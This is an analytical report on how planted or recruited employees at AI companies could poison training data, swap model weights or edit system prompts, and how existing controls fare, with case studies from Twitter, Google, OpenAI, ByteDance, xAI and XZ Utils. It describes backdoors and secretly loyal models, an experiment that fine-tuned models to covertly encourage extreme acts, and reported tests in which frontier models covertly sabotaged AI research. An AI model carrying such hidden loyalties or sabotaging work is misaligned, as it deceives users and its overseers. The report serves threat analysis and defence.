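# Planted and recruited employees at AI companies: how they could alter training data or model weights, and which controls would catch them

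## What could an insider at an AI company change?

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as someone whom an organisation trusts with access to things it values, and who exploits that access, or intends to, in ways that could cause harm. At a company that trains large AI models, those things include the training data, the training software, and the weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. An employee could copy the weights and give the company's product to someone else, or alter the data or weights and change what the product does for everyone who uses it.

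A state could want an insider to steal from an AI company or to tamper with its models. Prosecutors have charged technology workers with stealing AI secrets, and employees have reportedly tampered with a model or its training. But no public case shows a state using an employee to change how a model behaves. Concern that this could happen is based on what employees can access and on experiments in which researchers tampered with their own models.

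### Secrecy and integrity

Computer security specialists aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, applies these three goals to AI. Confidentiality means that the weights, the training data and users' conversations stay secret. Integrity means that nobody has made unauthorised changes to the weights, the data or the systems used for training. Availability means that the service runs. Companies already have a strong motive to keep it running, since an outage costs them money straight away. Confidentiality has had more attention since RAND, a US research organisation, published a framework for protecting model weights in 2024, but Banerjee and Aarne found nothing comparable for integrity. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et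 al., 2026) extends the work on confidentiality to the know-how behind the models, some of which an employee could give away in a brief conversation.

Security teams have to look for different things to catch theft and tampering. A thief has to move a large file out of the company. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the chip company NVIDIA, gives the model's size as 550 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, that is about a terabyte, and a company can watch for a transfer of that size. Tampering can require only a small addition. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 documents were enough. Banerjee points out in a shorter version of the argument that even perfect protection against theft does not rule out that somebody has changed the model.

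Legitimate access makes it easier for an insider to steal a model's weights or to poison its training data, that is, to add or alter examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US government research programme, the insider can skip the elaborate intrusion that an outsider would need. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that an outsider who plants text on the public web does not know whether, or when, a developer will collect it. Their malicious insider has privileged access to the data, the training code or the weights, but must get past the company's code review, data audits, access restrictions and pre-release tests.

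Tampering is also harder to detect in a model than in ordinary software. People write software so that others can read it, and anyone with the source code can, in the best case, rebuild the program and compare the result bit by bit. Nobody can read a model's weights in the same way to see how it will behave. Training a frontier model twice on the same data produces different weights, so a rebuild would prove little even for the few organisations that could afford one. Repair is also slow. Zingg and colleagues report that lighter fixes are unreliable and sometimes only teach the model to hide the fault better, which leaves retraining from scratch as the only sure remedy. Their comparison concerns outside users of openly published models. A company's own staff have logs and intermediate files that outsiders often lack, which should somewhat narrow the gap between models and software.

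### From raw text to a released model

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the document that accompanied one of the company's models in June 2026, lists the model's training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (material generated by other models). Anthropic cleaned the data by removing duplicates and using classifiers, among other methods. Collecting data can take years. For example, Anthropic (2026) gives a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026 in its public summary of the training content of Claude Opus 5. After cleaning the data, developers select what to train on. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers had a cleaned pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and trained on a mix of 6 trillion.

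The people who can change the training data at this point are the engineers who run the crawlers, the staff who buy or license datasets, and the researchers who write the filters and decide how much of each source goes in. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) credits 68 people with work on pre-training data alone, though some of them may never have had write access to the final dataset.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. Nemotron 3 Ultra was pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens. Research engineers write the training software, others start and monitor the run, and infrastructure staff keep the machines working. Depending on their permissions, they could alter the code, the settings, or which data reaches the model. Olmo 3's developers followed the main run with two further rounds, on specialised material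 and on long documents, drawing on pools of 2 trillion and 640 billion tokens. One contributor can supply a larger share of these smaller sets.

Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape how the model behaves. In fine-tuning, the model learns from example conversations. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Post-training researchers choose the examples and design the scoring, other engineers build the practice tasks, and contractors write or rate answers. Martin and Mercer say that many technology companies give this writing and rating work to poorly paid gig workers and know little about those workers' values.

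Banerjee and Aarne think an insider matters most in post-training. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, which outsiders can seldom reach except through the ratings that users give a chatbot. An employee can reach the data and also study the company's filters. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly than web text, because they know about outside poisoners and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. This is a guess, and they offer no measurements of what companies do. Post-training is also a better target because anything slipped in during pre-training has to survive all the training that follows.

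Throughout training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Anyone with write access to the storage could in principle alter a checkpoint or carry out a model swap, replacing the approved weights with another set. A swap bypasses every control on the training data, because the substitute was not trained on the approved data.

At release, evaluation and safety staff test the model, and engineers often compress the weights before copying them to the servers that answer users. An evaluator could leave a worrying result out of the record, and an engineer could deploy the wrong file. Finally, product staff write the system prompt, which is text that the company places before every conversation. Changing it can alter the model's behaviour for every user at once, without any training or change to the weights.

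Job titles are only a rough guide to what an insider can do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide from the same think tank as *AI Integrity*, distinguishes employees and contractors who can only query an internal model from those who can fine-tune it and those who can access its weights. It recommends that companies confidentially tell regulators roughly how many people are in each group. Executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business need, while junior engineers work on the pipeline every day and their actions attract less notice.

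### Planted, recruited, coerced, self-motivated

A planted insider is already working for an outside party when the company hires them, while a recruited insider joins in good faith and changes sides later. A coerced insider acts under threat and may have no sympathy for the state giving the orders. A self-motivated insider acts out of grievance or conviction, with no outside party behind them.

These categories mix two questions that Martin and Mercer keep apart: when the person first became inclined to do harm, and how far someone outside is directing them. They write that most known insiders turned after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Known cases may undercount planted employees, though, since one with professional support is presumably harder to discover than a colleague who turned out of anger. They consider insiders the most dangerous when a capable outside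 party, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. They add that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gave them.

Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely source of an integrity attack and insiders as moderately likely, but note that the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI systems carry out AI research themselves. He cites no case, so the forecast should be treated only as an informed opinion. The companies' own statements are better evidence of how exposed they are. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders required security investments beyond what it had achieved.

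### What tampering could aim at

Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or wasteful of computing power. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker's aims, through a general political slant, a backdoor or a secret loyalty.

They regard sabotage as relatively easy to detect, because benchmarks and routine monitoring would show the drop in performance. Banerjee is more cautious in his shorter version, saying that some tampering could spoil a model's real work without moving its benchmark scores, and that engineers may struggle to find the cause even when a score does fall. He mentions Stuxnet as a precedent. That malicious software, which observers widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings.

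A general political slant, for instance in favour of the Chinese Communist Party, could do wide damage if officials and the public relied on the model. Banerjee and Aarne still call it the least concerning form of subversion, because the slant has to appear consistently to have its effect, so evaluators can find it by asking many questions on sensitive topics. Their argument is strongest for a blatant slant. A mild one is harder to identify because people disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. Removing a slant is harder than finding it, since it is hard to trace to particular examples among trillions of tokens.

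A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. For example, a coding model might write flawed code only when it recognises a US government project. Because the behaviour can stay dormant throughout testing, Banerjee and Aarne rank backdoors as harder to detect than a slant. Banerjee doubts that a backdoor with a trigger as broad as "any American codebase" would get through testing unnoticed. A backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it takes effect only where that phrase appears.

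A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or state across many situations, with or without a trigger. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes such loyalties by how wide a range of circumstances activates them and how freely the model chooses its actions in response. At the narrow end of both dimensions, a secret loyalty is hardly different from a backdoor. At the broad end, the model looks for opportunities to act on its loyalty in every conversation and picks its own methods. Banerjee and Aarne consider this broad form the most severe long-term threat, since testers may have no fixed trigger or telltale output to search for.

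In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned open models of three sizes to be secretly loyal to one politician. They trained the models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit the politician, but only with users whose views already leaned that way. At every size, the models did this in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition and in 2.5% or less of similar conversations that did not.

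### Could a model now carry a broad secret loyalty?

In *AI Integrity*, published in the first half of 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf, though they expected this to change in the near future. Banerjee had written in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, in October 2025, that an attacker would gain nothing valuable by giving a secret loyalty to Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model of that year. He thought a model could pass a loyalty on to its successors only if it could, among other things, do the engineering and research work of a junior employee and carry out a project from start to finish.

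Models at the end of 2026 can do that kind of work, and companies use them as autonomous coding and research agents in their own labs. In tests that Anthropic described in summer 2026, frontier models covertly sabotaged AI research they objected to. So the judgement that models lack the agency is out of date. The tests do not show whether an insider could use that agency, because nobody had trained those models to serve an outside party.

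In May 2026, Banerjee revised his view and named three conditions for a catastrophic secret loyalty. First, the attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty into the model, which he thinks is already possible or nearly so. Second, the model must be capable enough, and placed well enough, to act on the loyalty, which he expects to be true once AI can automate AI research. Third, the model must be able to conceal the loyalty. He finds this condition the least certain of the three, because developers can read much of a model's written reasoning and close off private channels in a way no employer can with a human agent.

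The first condition is less secure than it sounds, because the effects of training sometimes spread further than intended. In one experiment, models fine-tuned on insecure code endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans. An insider whose attempt misfired like that would have produced a model whose behavior revealed that something was wrong. Banerjee sees little sign of this problem in the narrow loyalties researchers have built so far, but those are the easy cases. Kwon and colleagues list whether current methods can produce broader loyalties as an open question, and nobody has publicly built one.

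## How have states gained access to people inside technology companies?

States have already placed and recruited employees at technology companies, for purposes other than tampering with AI models. Saudi officials recruited Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015, and North Korea has placed large numbers of remote workers with foreign employers under false names. Two more recent cases involve engineers at companies that train frontier models. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, of stealing AI trade secrets, and prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, over a recording device in a conference room. No court has found that a state directed either man.

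### Saudi recruits at Twitter

According to the Department of Justice, between November 2014 and May 2015 Saudi officials and a Saudi national named Ahmed Almutairi persuaded two Twitter employees to use their staff credentials to look up the email addresses and phone numbers behind anonymous accounts that criticised the Saudi government. Both employees already worked at Twitter when they were approached, so they were recruited rather than planted.

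Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, which put him in contact with Saudi officials. Gonzales reported in *Two Twitter Employees Charged with Spying for Saudi Arabia* that he was not authorised to view users' private information but allegedly did so in return for up to $300,000 and a Hublot watch. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep the site running, had no work reason to view users' details either, but prosecutors said he looked up more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015. Neither man had to break into any system, because Twitter's internal tools showed user records to staff who did not need them for their work.

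Twitter seems to have learned of this from Western intelligence officials. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that they had warned the company in late 2015, about a year after the first approach to Abouammo and half a year after Alzabarah began his searches. When Twitter confronted Alzabarah, he left the country the next day and resigned by email on the way, according to Security Magazine. He took a job in Saudi Arabia that let him continue working for the kingdom. Abouammo had left Twitter months before the confrontation. When FBI agents questioned him in October 2018, he gave them a false invoice to explain the money.

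Prosecutors charged all three men in 2019, but only Abouammo stood trial. In August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, money laundering and falsifying records, among other counts. A judge later sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but sent the case back for a new sentence.

In December 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a court in San Francisco could try Abouammo over an invoice he had created at home in Seattle. A ruling in his favor would overturn his conviction on the records count but not the jury's finding that he worked for a foreign government. That finding makes his case the strongest public evidence that a state has recruited staff at an American technology company.

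### North Korean remote workers

North Korea gets its own people hired at technology companies. The US government warned in 2022 that the country had thousands of IT workers abroad, mostly in China and Russia, who earned money for the state. They apply for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed identities. The employer mails a laptop to a US address, where an accomplice keeps it running so that the worker can log in from another country and appear to be in the United States. Investigators call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm.

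Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona from 2020 to 2023. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The Justice Department said she had helped North Koreans get work at 309 US companies using the identities of 68 Americans, and that the scheme had brought in more than $17 million. The employers included a Silicon Valley technology company, a car maker and an aerospace manufacturer. In June 2025, the department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. United Nations experts estimated in 2024 that IT workers earned North Korea between $250 million and $600 million a year.

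Those figures measure income. A worker's access depended on the job, and many of the jobs were in software development, where employees need to be able to change the company's code. In June 2025 prosecutors said that someone abroad had used a laptop belonging to a Californian defence contractor, which makes AI-powered equipment, to open technical files in early 2024. Some of the files were subject to US arms export controls. In January 2025 the FBI had warned that North Korean workers were copying employers' code to their own accounts and, once discovered, demanding money to keep it private. At least one worker altered an employer's code to steal cryptocurrency.

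Some of these workers lasted only hours, while others stayed for years. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean after four video interviews and a clean background check. He began loading malicious software as soon as his laptop arrived, and the company's security staff isolated the machine about 25 minutes after the first alert. Security staff have much less to notice when a worker just does the job. In December 2024, prosecutors indicted 14 North Koreans over a scheme that had run for about six years and earned at least $88 million.

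The applicants may not need to be good engineers. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its Claude models to pass interviews and then do the work, and that some seemed unable to write code or professional English without help. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a state can now choose applicants from a wider pool of people.

The main aim has been to earn wages for a government under sanctions, with theft and extortion secondary. Prosecutors usually don't name the employers, so it is unclear from the official figures whether any of them trained large models. Someone using a false identity from abroad would find it hard to hold an on-site research job, but easier to hold a remote contract writing or rating training examples, work that feeds directly into post-training.

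### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google under his own name in 2019. According to the Department of Justice, his work included developing software for the company's supercomputing data centres. Google gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform, and the AI models and applications that ran on them. The company later described him as a junior employee.

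Prosecutors said that Ding began stealing from Google three years after he joined, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, summarises the evidence at trial. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. The pages described Google's custom chips, the software they use to communicate, and the software that combines thousands of them into one machine for training large models. The government considered 105 of the documents trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. By early 2023 Ding was setting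 up his own AI company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In the original indictment, the Department of Justice listed Google's defences, which were ordinary for a company. They included guards, cameras at most building entrances, floors that only certain badges could open, and a data-loss-prevention system that monitored and logged certain data transfers. Prosecutors said Ding got past that system by pasting text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop and changing the format before he uploaded it. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* adds that the transfers set off no alarms. The badge system also failed, because a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the US office while he was in China to make it look as if he were in the office.

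Google noticed one later upload. According to the indictment, an investigator asked Ding about it in early December 2023, and Ding said he had only wanted evidence of his own work. He signed a statement saying he had deleted the files, but did not mention the hundreds he had uploaded earlier. That month he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer, and on 26 December he resigned.

Three days later, Google officials learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) that Google then suspended his access, searched his network activity history and found the uploads. The first was about 19 months old. Google had held the records all along, but nobody searched them thoroughly until the company heard about Ding's appearance from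 outside.

Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024. In February 2025 the Department of Justice also alleged that he had intended to benefit the Chinese government. His lawyers told the jury that he had planned a company while still employed at a large one, as many Silicon Valley founders do, and that the files were personal notes on his work. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the material to anyone. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

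On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. Each theft conviction carries up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, although Business Today (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* that Ding is appealing.

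The US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities on 19 October. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Ding's company Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three entities connected to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

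### Does Ding's case count as espionage?

Under US law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, while theft of trade secrets does not. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes this as the only difference between the two sets of charges. Chhabria accepted that Ding took the files but found too little evidence of that intent or knowledge.

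The prosecution's argument, which the jury accepted, had some substance. Ding's presentations to investors cited China's national policies on AI. He applied for a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai, one of the programmes that encourage people to bring their skills to China, and wrote that he would help the country reach an international level of computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with a supercomputer and custom chips.

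But a founder who needs money in China has good reason to cite national policy, whether or not he cares about serving the state. The talent-plan application dates from late 2023, months after most of the copying, and Chhabria found no proof of the required intent or knowledge during the period that mattered. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That sounds more like a man acting for his own benefit than an intelligence operation. The later sanctions don't show otherwise, because the law behind them covers anyone who takes part in or benefits from significant theft of US trade secrets, whether or not a government is involved.

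Ding is therefore better classed as a self-motivated insider with business ties to China than as a spy, unless a higher court restores the espionage verdicts. Counting him as a state's agent would inflate the small number of known cases. His efforts were feeble and disorganised, but he still copied confidential files for most of a year, so someone with training and professional direction could presumably do at least as well. Talent plans also let a government benefit from insiders it never recruited, since people with valuable knowledge come forward by themselves.

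### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and they have not alleged that any state directed him. He has not stood trial and is presumed innocent.

Alfozan is a Saudi national who spent five years at Meta before OpenAI hired him in July 2025. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, describes him as an engineering lead on OpenAI's platform for AI agents. On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found one plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) dates its installation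 to about 28 September. Executives often discussed unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments in that room, and Alfozan had no authority to attend those meetings.

The FBI says security cameras had recorded him near the room on several earlier dates. It also says he used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building and encrypting an audio recorder, and asked a workplace tool where executives met. OpenAI says it used its own models to analyse the device and work out who had planted it.

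The search team found the hidden recorder after two days, but prosecutors have since claimed that the recording began earlier. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one of them with representatives of a foreign government, along with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. Prosecutors made this claim in a dispute over bail, and the defence has not yet had the chance to test it at trial. If it is correct, the search team missed earlier recording.

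OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and agreed with the bureau on when to dismiss Alfozan, to avoid disturbing the investigation. OpenAI says that in the meantime it suspended his network access, took his equipment, put him on leave and barred him from parts of the office. On 5 October, according to the FBI, he entered the same conference room and looked behind the television. Around the same day, he allegedly left a bag containing a second recorder in another room. Forlini calls this a breakdown in security. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October.

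The suspicion of a Saudi connection comes from his contacts. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). They also cite messages to officials at the Saudi communications ministry. Prosecutors say the Saudi government booked one-way flights home for the family for 12 October (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bond. A government might do these things because it was running an agent, or because it wanted to hire a talented citizen and then help him out of trouble. Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to enrich himself, to help a foreign government, or both.

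Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on 19 October as a flight risk, but on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Alfozan was to pay half of the bond, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which cites CNBC's reporting. Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now."

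Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete. They had said in October that it might lead to more serious charges. On 25 November they asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a hearing was set for 3 December.

### From access for theft to access for tampering

| Case | How they got in | What they could reach | Time unnoticed | What exposed them | What courts have established |
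|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2014–15 | Saudi officials recruited serving employees | Users' private details | About 6 to 12 months | Reported warning from Western intelligence officials | Abouammo acted as a Saudi agent; the other two men have not stood trial |
| North Korean remote workers | Applied for jobs under false identities | Company code and internal files, depending on the job | From under an hour to years | Security software in one case, criminal investigations in others | Accomplices convicted; many workers out of reach |
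| Ding, Google | Ordinary hire in 2019 | Designs and software for AI data centres | About 19 months | His appearance at an investor event in Beijing | Theft of trade secrets; acquittal on espionage; appeal pending |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Ordinary hire in 2025 | Allegedly, conversations in an executive room | Two days for one device; allegedly longer for the recording | A search for listening devices | Nothing yet |

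Most of what these people allegedly did required only permission to read files, which is separate from permission to change them. Twitter's tools let Abouammo and Alzabarah look up user records, but that doesn't show they could have altered the service. Hiding a microphone requires only access to the room. OpenAI says it has no indications that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover what his job allowed him to change. He worked on agents, which are software that uses models, so he may have had no role in training the models themselves.

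Ding was closer to the training process. He wrote software for the data centres where Google trains its models, so he could presumably propose changes to that software as part of his normal duties. It is not publicly known whether he could have put a change into use without a colleague's approval. He had access to confidential information about AI models, but there is no public sign that he could edit a training dataset or overwrite a checkpoint.

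The North Korean cases best support the inference, although they have had the least to do with AI companies. Software developers must be able to change code to do their jobs, so an employer that hires a planted developer gives that person some ability to tamper from the first day. How much damage they could do to a model depends on which code they work on and who checks it.

Someone with read-only access can still help another person tamper. Banerjee and Aarne discuss insiders who study a company's data filters, and a person who can read the filtering code could describe it to a colleague or outsider who can add data. Recordings of executive meetings might reveal when a training run will start or which supplier will provide the data. There is no public evidence that anyone has used stolen material in this way.

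The ways these people were discovered would not work well for detecting tampering. Ding exposed himself by presenting to investors in an attempt to profit from what he knew. Someone who had tampered with a model would not need to appear in public, and the company would release the altered product itself. However, an altered file stays on the company's own machines, where investigators can examine it later, while a thief can take the proof away. Even so, the lack of a public case of tampering by a state is only weak evidence that none has happened.

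A state's willingness to steal doesn't prove that it would tamper with a model. Saudi Arabia wanted the identities of its critics and North Korea wanted money, and both could use what they got immediately. A state that alters a model has to wait for the company to finish training and release it, and the change may not survive. The state could also lose a well-placed employee if the tampering is discovered. States may find these risks more worthwhile as governments and companies give AI models more work to do, but none of the four cases shows a state tampering with a model.

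## Has an insider ever altered a model, its training or its software?

Two AI companies have said that someone inside tampered with their systems. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with colleagues' training runs. In 2025 xAI twice blamed politically slanted behaviour by its chatbot, Grok, on unauthorised changes to the system prompt. Outside AI, a contributor to the free compression program XZ Utils spent more than two years earning its maintainer's trust and then hid a backdoor in the program.

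### The intern at ByteDance

Tian Keyu was a graduate student at Peking University and an intern on ByteDance's commercial technology team, which works on advertising. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix, quotes the notice the company sent to all staff that November. According to the notice, in June and July he wrote and altered code to attack the training of the team's research projects because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources.

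On 18 October, messages in several WeChat groups claimed that the hacked code had spread to more than 8,000 chips and that losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars, according to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*. The next day, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern but denied that the damage exceeded $10 million. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reports that the company also said its commercial services and large language models were unaffected.

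ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), far less than the rumoured figure. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes this as an unusually large sum to demand from an intern. The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which cites Bloomberg reporters who saw the ruling. An appeal was pending in October 2026. The award is a sixteenth of ByteDance's claim, but it doesn't establish how much harm Tian did, since a court may reduce a claim simply because wasted computing time is hard to price.

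Several former colleagues, writing under their own names, published a much more serious account in October 2026. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026), on the business site Huxiu, summarises their account and warns that it gives only one side. The colleagues say the trouble began in March 2024, three months before the dates in the company's notice. The model in a small image-generation project called LlamaGen kept failing to learn, and the lead researcher spent weeks checking settings and storage. Training recovered once he replaced a shared file with a copy from the internet, but the team concluded only months later that somebody had corrupted the original.

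The faults then spread to Goku, a large video-generation project with priority for computing power. Runs crashed every few hours, and weeks of checkpoints became useless. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts to find the cause, and suspected the network equipment among other things. On 30 July one of them examined a machine that kept malfunctioning and found that someone had altered its copy of PyTorch, the standard software for training models. According to the colleagues, login records for the relevant period showed that Tian was the only person other than the machine's regular users who had logged in. They say investigators found matching scripts in his personal storage the next day.

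An anonymous report from December 2024, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, helps to explain why the search took so long. The alleged changes were on the machines, outside the system that recorded edits to the team's code, so engineers could read the project's whole history and see nothing wrong. Routinely comparing the installed software with the official release would probably have shown the change much sooner. The report also alleges that Tian altered the finished weights of colleagues' models, and that he attended the meetings where they discussed the faults and adjusted his code based on what he heard.

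Tian admits to much less. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) quotes a podcast in which he said he had stopped or frozen another intern's programs about five times in about ten days. He said this intern had been shutting down other people's work and that the team's managers had done nothing about it. He rejects the word "poisoning" but accepts the damages. People at ByteDance say he had earlier denied everything and blamed a different intern. By mid-October 2026 he had not publicly answered the detailed allegations.

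Both sides agree that an intern deliberately disrupted a colleague's training runs. In its notice, ByteDance also alleges that he altered code and that the disruption lasted up to two months, and the colleagues allege still more. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked three of the named witnesses and found that they had worked at ByteDance, two of them as joint first authors of Goku. They were well placed to know what happened, but they have a grievance, and the public has seen their summary of the evidence rather than the full logs.

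All of these versions describe sabotage in Banerjee and Aarne's sense. Nobody has alleged that Tian made a model serve an outside party. The colleagues also say that a demonstration of Tian's own image model, which teammates tried and liked, ran an openly available model called PixArt. That would be closer to subversion, though the alleged motive was vanity rather than espionage. If the claim is true, people who judged the system only by its pictures did not notice that the model had been swapped.

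### Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without approval and that the company had removed it once users pointed it out.

The second change, to the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, was far more conspicuous. Gizmodo quotes xAI as saying that someone modified the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Wiggers (2025) reports in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* that Grok answered dozens of posts that day with talk of "white genocide" in South Africa, often when the subject had nothing to do with the country. Users discussed the replies all day, and xAI gave its explanation the following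 night.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but somebody "circumvented" it, according to the company statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not name the person or give a motive, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. Outsiders have only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised, and the company has an interest in blaming a rogue employee whether or not there was one.

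xAI promised extra checks so that employees could no longer change the prompt without review. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts, so that the public could examine and comment on every change, as IT-Online reports. Two months later, US lawmakers asked the company which checks it had actually put in place, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). Publishing the prompts would help outsiders to notice an alteration only if the published text is the text that the servers use, and an employee who can get round internal review might be able to change one without the other.

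Neither incident changed Grok's weights. Someone with the right permissions can edit a prompt in minutes, and the company can restore the old one just as fast. The May change was also easy to notice because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. If it had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, users might have taken it for an ordinary slant in the model.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

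XZ Utils is a file-compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years as what he called "an unpaid hobby project". Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan took over much of his work.

Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and kept sending useful ones. In spring 2022, people with otherwise unknown email addresses began to complain that Collin was too slow and to press him to appoint another maintainer. Collin, who had mentioned his poor mental health, replied that Tan might get a bigger role. Cox thinks the complainers were probably invented to put pressure on Collin. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan issued a first release.

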